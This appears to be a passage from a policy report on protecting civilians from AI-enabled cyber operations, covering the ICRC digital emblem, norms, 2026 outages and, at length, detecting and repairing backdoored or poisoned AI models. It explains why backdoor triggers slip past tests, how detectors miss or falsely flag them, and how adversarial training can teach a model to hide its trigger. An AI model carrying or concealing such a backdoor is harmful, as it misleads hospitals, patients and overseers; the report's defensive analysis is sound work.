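Both guidance documents are voluntary, and there seems to be no public count of the organisations that follow them. The World Economic Forum's annual cybersecurity survey offers an indirect measure. The share of organisations with a process to assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The figures are self-reported, and such a process may not include checking training data or rehearsing manual work.

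Binding rules are better evidence that operators will prepare. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their continuity plans and have exit strategies for suppliers that support critical functions. These rules prepare banks well for an outage, but a bank could pass every continuity test while using a poisoned fraud-detection model.

### What states and humanitarian bodies can add

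#### The digital emblem

The ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. A hospital or aid organisation would add a signed marker to its systems that an attacker's software could find and verify. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* identifies the chosen design as the Authentic Digital Emblem. Its designers want attackers to be able to check for the marker without revealing themselves, since few would check otherwise.

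A digital emblem marking protected systems, such as those of hospitals, could reduce accidental damage from malware if it works. Malware could be written to check for the emblem and stay inactive wherever it found one, much as Stuxnet checked for the one kind of plant it was supposed to damage. Attack planners could also learn from the emblem that a cloud region hosts a hospital, which cloud providers rarely disclose, and could then no longer claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable.

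One objection to the digital emblem is that it would help malicious attackers find hospitals. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that people might have feared the same for military ambulances in 1864, when the Red Cross emblem was adopted, but that visibility made them safer. The comparison is less reassuring when the attackers are criminals who choose hospitals because they expect them to pay. The digital emblem also wouldn't cover banks or ports, and it wouldn't stop a developer from training a hospital's model on poisoned public data.

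The digital emblem is still a prototype, and Swissinfo reports that testing and refining it will take several years. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026 with partners including Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Microsoft, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

Technical standards are also unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, must agree on requirements, then an overall design, then a protocol. The IETF scheduled a final review of the requirements for November 2025 (IETF, *Digital Emblems (diem)*), but they were still in draft in July 2026 (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Emblems*). The United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, plans a technical report for January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*).

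#### Norms on critical infrastructure

Since 2015, UN member states have had a voluntary norm against cyber activity that breaches international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its services to the public. The norm could discourage deliberate attacks on a power grid, but it is poorly suited to preventing unintended harm. It also depends on obligations that states interpret differently.

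Interface adds that states have no common definition of critical infrastructure, and some keep their lists secret. German law counts only some hospitals as critical for cybersecurity purposes. The norm, read literally, might not cover an operation that disabled a smaller hospital, even if patients died.

Interface proposes seven warning signs of irresponsible state operations outside armed conflict, based on work with a group of 38 researchers and practitioners. One is physical injury or death, whatever the operator intended, and another is losing control of self-spreading malware. A third is preparing a military system for later sabotage. Interface's example is a corrupted fighter jet update that disables the aircraft under set conditions. Conti's plan to put backdoors in an adversary's military AI would probably fit this third sign, however narrow the triggers. The list is more specific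 than the UN norm, but it has no legal force and works only if victims identify the attacker and respond.

In 2018, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of experts, proposed a norm against tampering with products during development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. This norm fits poisoned base models better, but one poisoned model might not meet the condition about stability, and it is unclear whether misleading documents on a public website count as tampering with a product.

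#### Talks in late 2026

The UN's new permanent forum on digital security, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC urged states there to develop a shared understanding of how IHL protects civilians, infrastructure and data. States can negotiate at the forum but have not settled their disagreements.

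On 7 December, 133 states issued a declaration on the rules of war at a conference in Jordan. Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) reports that they promised to keep military AI under human control and to review their support for warring parties in light of those parties' compliance with international humanitarian law. Withholding support could put real pressure on a belligerent, but the declaration lets each state decide when to do so. Israel did not sign, according to Al-Monitor's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026).

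#### Shared rules with cloud companies

Buzatu proposes talks among states, armed forces, companies and civil society on AI-enabled military operations, including those that run on private clouds. The proposal follows the example of the Montreux Document of 2008, in which states set out existing law and good practice for private military companies without creating new obligations. The talks would cover shared infrastructure, audits and the duties of providers. The proposal's success would depend on armed forces and providers disclosing information that both prefer to keep secret.

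Companies can already refuse some military work on their own. In autumn 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services after reports that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The decision concerned surveillance, not the safety of other customers. An army that loses one provider may move to another that also serves hospitals, so common rules would protect civilians better than one company's refusal.

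### How well the precautions cover each kind of disruption

These precautions protect least well against corruption. Most measures against it work only if someone notices the fault, or if the tampering happened after the publisher recorded a clean version.

| Precaution | Corruption | Manipulation | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible or short effects | No, once the data are public | Yes, for signals, but not for decisions already made | Yes, if the machines restart |
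| Target check in the attacker's code | No | No, for broadcast signals | Yes, for damage but not for spread |
| Separate military computing | No, if both sides use the same data or model | Little | Yes |
| Data provenance checks | Partly | Partly, if the sender signs the inputs | No |
| Limits on what AI controls | Partly, because small errors get through | Partly, because small errors get through | No |
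| Second supplier | Only with different training data | Only with a different input | Yes, if it is independent |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Only after someone notices | Only after someone notices | Yes, for work that staff can do by hand |
| Digital emblem | No | Little | Partly, once it is in use |

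## Detecting the tampering and repairing the damage

A poisoned model can be harder to detect than a cloud outage, which customers notice within minutes. The model keeps giving answers, most of them right, and staff may blame the wrong ones on bad luck or on each other.

The delay in noticing can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a poisoned model puts four patients a day too low on a hospital's waiting list. Staff would have 12 cases to recheck if they noticed after three days, but about 2,900 if they noticed after two years. A planner can roughly estimate the length of an outage from how long servers take to restart, but has almost no basis for estimating how long a backdoor will stay hidden.

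Late detection also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. A court can judge only harm that someone has connected to a cyber operation, and a patient who waited too long for a scan may never learn that software was involved. By the time anyone suspects a model, its supplier may have replaced it and deleted the logs.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Investigators usually start by checking what changed just before the failure. They look for traces of an intruder, such as unfamiliar logins or commands, and try to reproduce the failure on the same equipment. Two American cases from 2026, neither of them an attack on AI, show that the first impression can be wrong or incomplete.

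#### The November outages

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Microsoft had suffered a worldwide outage two days earlier, and by 17 November United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had also had failures. Many people suspected an attack. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat Hakeem Jeffries asked whether "some malignant activity" was involved, and that the activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries without evidence.

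*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports more mundane explanations for several outages. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The NSA's network failed during scheduled maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to the rush to patch PHP. Officials said they had no indication that the outages were connected or malicious.

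The FAA's inquiry is the best documented. The agency's contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, when routers across the network began receiving more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said intelligence and security agencies had seen none of the chatter or "footprints" that normally accompany a cyberattack (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). The router went to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, where the FBI offered help.

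A router in Amarillo, Texas, which technicians had upgraded weeks earlier, complicated the diagnosis by starting to flood the network at the same time. The simultaneous problems in two distant devices might mean that one attacker controlled both, or that both had the same fault. Duffy doubted that the installer had sabotaged the network, but said two days after the failure that nobody yet knew the root cause.

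On 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account, reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A first attempt to install the router had failed on 21 October. On 13 November, a technician forced the installation through on a flawed fibre-optic line, and the resulting flood of messages made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Both accounts describe an accident, but they differ on what was at fault, and L3Harris runs the network it was helping to investigate.

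Whittaker (2026), who has reported on security for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that attacks almost never cause big outages. That is a sensible starting assumption, but attackers were active in the same weeks as the outages. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, and JPMorgan had a security incident involving customer data, separate from its outage. An investigator who finds an intruder therefore still has to show that the intruder caused the failure.

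#### The freezers

In late August 2026, refrigeration failed at shops on US military bases. DysruptionHub's *Military commissary refrigeration failures raise cyber questions* (2026) found public reports from at least 12 shops in nine states. At Fort Huachuca in Arizona, every freezer went into defrost mode although the power stayed on. Under the shops' engineering guidance, a timer starts the defrosting and a temperature limit ends it, with a time limit as a backup. A single broken part would therefore not easily explain a shop full of spoiled food, but a fault in the control software might. As of 31 August, officials had disclosed no cause and no evidence of malicious activity.

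In October, attackers overrode the temperature controls on cooling units in more than 350 French shops, and some units overheated and caught fire. By the end of the month, the Pentagon was treating the American freezer failures as a suspected hack, according to four officials cited in *Exclusive-Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say* (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026). Investigators could now compare the two cases, but they had still published no forensic evidence about the American freezers.

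Parry (2026) points out in *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* that a freezer that stops cooling suggests a mechanical fault or a power cut, whereas changed settings raise the question of who had access to the controls. Nobody has publicly identified a suspect, shown that the same group caused both sets of failures, or established whether the US shops used the brand of controller involved in many of the French failures.

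#### Naming the attacker

Even when an attack is obvious, naming the attacker takes time. Western governments publicly blamed Russia for the Viasat attack about 11 weeks after it happened, and Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to blame it for NotPetya. In both cases, investigators had malicious code to study.

Poisoned data may leave investigators little evidence. A false map entry could be sabotage or a typing error, and the person who posted it may have done so years earlier under a false name. A backdoor is better evidence of intent, because an honest mistake seldom makes a model misbehave only in response to one odd phrase. If investigators can find out what text planted the backdoor, they could also search web archives for it. Even then, they would have to connect an anonymous author to a government.

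### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A test reveals a backdoor only if the test contains the trigger. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one request in a million. A hospital that tries 10,000 ordinary requests before adopting the model has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the model then handles a million requests a day across all its customers, the trigger will appear about once a day, and each wrong answer will look like an isolated mistake.

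Tampering is hard to detect from the rest of the model's behaviour. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, for example, had ordinary test scores. Reading the inputs may not help either. *TrapVLA* (2026) studied models that control robots, using triggers that read like normal instructions. The researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to judge 185 instructions one at a time, without telling it what a trigger looked like. It identified none of the 148 that contained a trigger.

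### How well detectors work

Since ordinary tests are so weak, researchers look for signs of tampering inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three such signs:

- A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner can get it to repeat fragments of them.
- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the request, and its output becomes much less varied.
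- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner need not guess the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the fragments, scores them against these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It works without any information about what the backdoor does.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detects tampering by examining how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every word fragment that an image generator recognises, to see whether a small add-on file makes the generator respond strangely to any of them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran a blind test in which the scanner had no information about which of eight language models were clean.

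| Detector | Tampering found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All 50 suspect models | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 models | All 5 clean models marked "suspicious", none "backdoored" |
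| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% of add-ons | 10.95% of clean add-ons |
| Codex in *TrapVLA* | 0 of 148 instructions | 0 of 37 clean instructions |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the figures for Microsoft's scanner and adds that it worked less consistently on six models whose behaviour, writing insecure code, was more variable. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models also does not rule out a high false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about once in 18 tries.

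False alarms can come from harmless differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* initially flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements fixed the problem, but a hospital scanning an outside developer's model won't know how it was trained.

When poisoned models are rare, even a scanner with a fairly low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean models than poisoned ones. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them poisoned, a scanner with *TokenScanner*'s error rates would catch nine or ten of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 1,094 clean ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be poisoned. If 1,000 were poisoned, about half of the flagged models would be. A scan is therefore much more useful when there is already some reason to suspect tampering.

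Detectors that check each request have a similar problem. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of requests to clean models. At those rates, staff at a hospital that sends 1,000 requests a day would have to review 52 to 76 false alarms daily.

#### Searching without knowing the trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests. Those requests were very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of ten test prompts and looked for the groups on which the models differed most.

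The researchers scored the resulting rankings from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the prompts most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. One backdoored model scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Another, whose trigger was a short artificial code, scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, a person still has to read the top of the list and work out what is wrong. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers, so a trigger unlike anything in the test set could be harder to find.

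Microsoft's scanner requires a backdoored model to repeat its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether one of their own backdoored models did this, and found only weak evidence that it did. Their method could strengthen that evidence, so the two methods may work better together.

Detecting that something is wrong with a model is easier than identifying the problem. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the abstract of a 2026 conference paper, reports on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to turn up jailbreaks, requests that get round a model's safety training and also work on clean models. An investigator could easily mistake a jailbreak for evidence of sabotage.

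Monitoring a model's internal activity while it works looks more promising. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and could tell triggered requests from others almost perfectly. However, the internal features that recognised the trigger did not always control the switch, so an engineer who disabled them might leave the backdoor working. Nearly all these results come from language models and image generators with backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a military model that reads radar returns.

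### Repairing the model

#### Returning to an earlier version

The repair that needs the least computing is to restore a version of the model from before the tampering. It needs almost none, provided someone kept that version. If someone poisoned a port's map data in March and the port finds out in September, it can restore February's model, but it will lose seven months of map changes.

It is hard to know which saved version of a model is clean. One detection method compares successive versions to find suspicious changes, but *BackFlush* (2026) notes that this method treats poisoning from early in training as normal. If the original web text was poisoned, every saved version may be affected.

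#### Retraining on clean data

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of only those poisoned examples that the developer finds and excludes. In the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so a developer who removed 150 of the 250 might have stopped it. Nobody knows whether 100 documents would also be too few for other attacks.

Retraining is also by far the most expensive repair. For a model of a given size, the computing needed rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. The largest model in that experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 50 million tokens and require about one five-thousandth as much computing. A developer will therefore be tempted to try fine-tuning first, and a clinic that adapted someone else's model has no realistic way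 to retrain it.

#### Fine-tuning

The experiments on later training found that fine-tuning on clean examples can remove most of a planted preference but leave a backdoor almost intact. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which backdoors also survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which uses examples meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach the model to hide its trigger better, so the developer would see the bad behaviour disappear from its tests and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

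*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more specialised form of training that disturbs the model's internal activity rather than its inputs. It removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that a particular model has no backdoor.

#### Machine unlearning

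Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Researchers developed it largely to avoid full retraining, as *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) divides the methods into exact and approximate ones.

Exact unlearning gives the same result as training without the removed examples. One way to reduce the computation this takes is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Only the models trained on those examples then need retraining. This works well for one person's medical record, but 250 poisoned documents scattered at random over 20 parts would almost certainly reach all 20, so every model would need retraining.

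Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model directly. It takes much less computation than retraining, but the evidence on its use against poisoned data is discouraging. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the methods received a list made up entirely of poisoned examples. Even with this help, which is about as much as a developer could hope for, the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour across several kinds of attack and model. This is probably because a model can stop reproducing a document without losing the behaviour it learned from it.

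*DUP* (2025) reports better results with a method that detects the poisoned examples and then trains the model to drop what it learned from them. In the paper's tests, this removed backdoors while preserving normal performance, but the method depends on the detector finding the right examples.

Unlearning can also create a new opening for attackers. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) showed that requests to remove clean examples can strengthen a weak hidden fault until it becomes a working attack. A supplier that deletes data on request should therefore retest its model afterwards.

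These repairs don't correct the decisions people made while the model was wrong. The hospital still has to find the 2,900 patients who were misranked, which it can do only if it recorded which version of the model ranked each patient.

### When the affected model belongs to a supplier

Civilian users often lack what they need to investigate tampering. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), someone checking a downloaded model usually has neither the training data nor a known clean version for comparison. A hospital that uses a model over the internet is worse off because it can only send requests and read the answers. It cannot run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files.

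A hospital may not know which model it uses, since its contract may be with a scheduling company that rents the model from someone else. An inventory of components helps only after somebody has announced a problem.

When a developer removes a backdoor from its model, the repair doesn't automatically reach every copy. Customers who use the model over the internet get the repair with the next update, but a payments firm that downloaded and adapted the old version still has the backdoor. It has to download the clean version, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the result, which costs money and may briefly make its fraud checks less accurate. A small firm might reasonably wait for proof that the backdoor affects it, which it may never get.

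### Who has to tell the users

Several laws require organisations to report security incidents, but lawmakers mostly had stolen data, software flaws and outages in mind. How well these laws cover a corrupted model depends on whether the model has already caused harm.

| Law | What organisations must report | Who must be told | Does it cover a backdoor nobody has used yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Breaches that destroy, alter or expose personal data | The data protection authority in most cases, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Only if the tampering also affected personal data |
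| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant incidents at organisations such as hospitals, energy firms and cloud providers | National authorities, and customers where appropriate | Possibly, if it could cause considerable damage |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, in digital products | National and EU cybersecurity bodies, and affected users | Unclear |
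| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, and systems that fail the Act's requirements | Authorities for incidents, and deployers for faulty systems | Yes, if the backdoor means the system fails the requirements |
| California's SB 53 | Among other things, tampering with a frontier model that results in death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |

The AI Act fits best. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients, to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A provider that finds a backdoor in such a system would probably have to correct or withdraw the system and inform the organisations using it, even if nobody had been hurt. But the EU is phasing in these duties, and much of the software in the earlier examples, such as a port's lorry routing, may not count as high-risk.

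The reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began in September 2026. They could cover a poisoned model inside a commercial product once an attacker uses the backdoor. Until then, a manufacturer could argue that nobody has exploited the flaw. The California law requires a report to the state but not to users.

All these duties depend on somebody knowing about the problem. A supplier that never scans its models has nothing to report. If a scan gives an ambiguous result, as with the five clean models marked "suspicious", the supplier has to decide whether to alarm its customers over what is probably a false positive.

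An army may be the party most likely to find a backdoor aimed at it, but it has the weakest duty to disclose it. The AI Act's exemption for purely military systems may cover the army's copy of the model, and NIS2 excludes public bodies that work mainly in defence. The United States has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies discover, but it lets them keep some secret. The government published the current rules in 2017, before poisoned language models were a practical concern. An army could therefore quietly replace its own copy of a base model while a hospital kept using the backdoored version.
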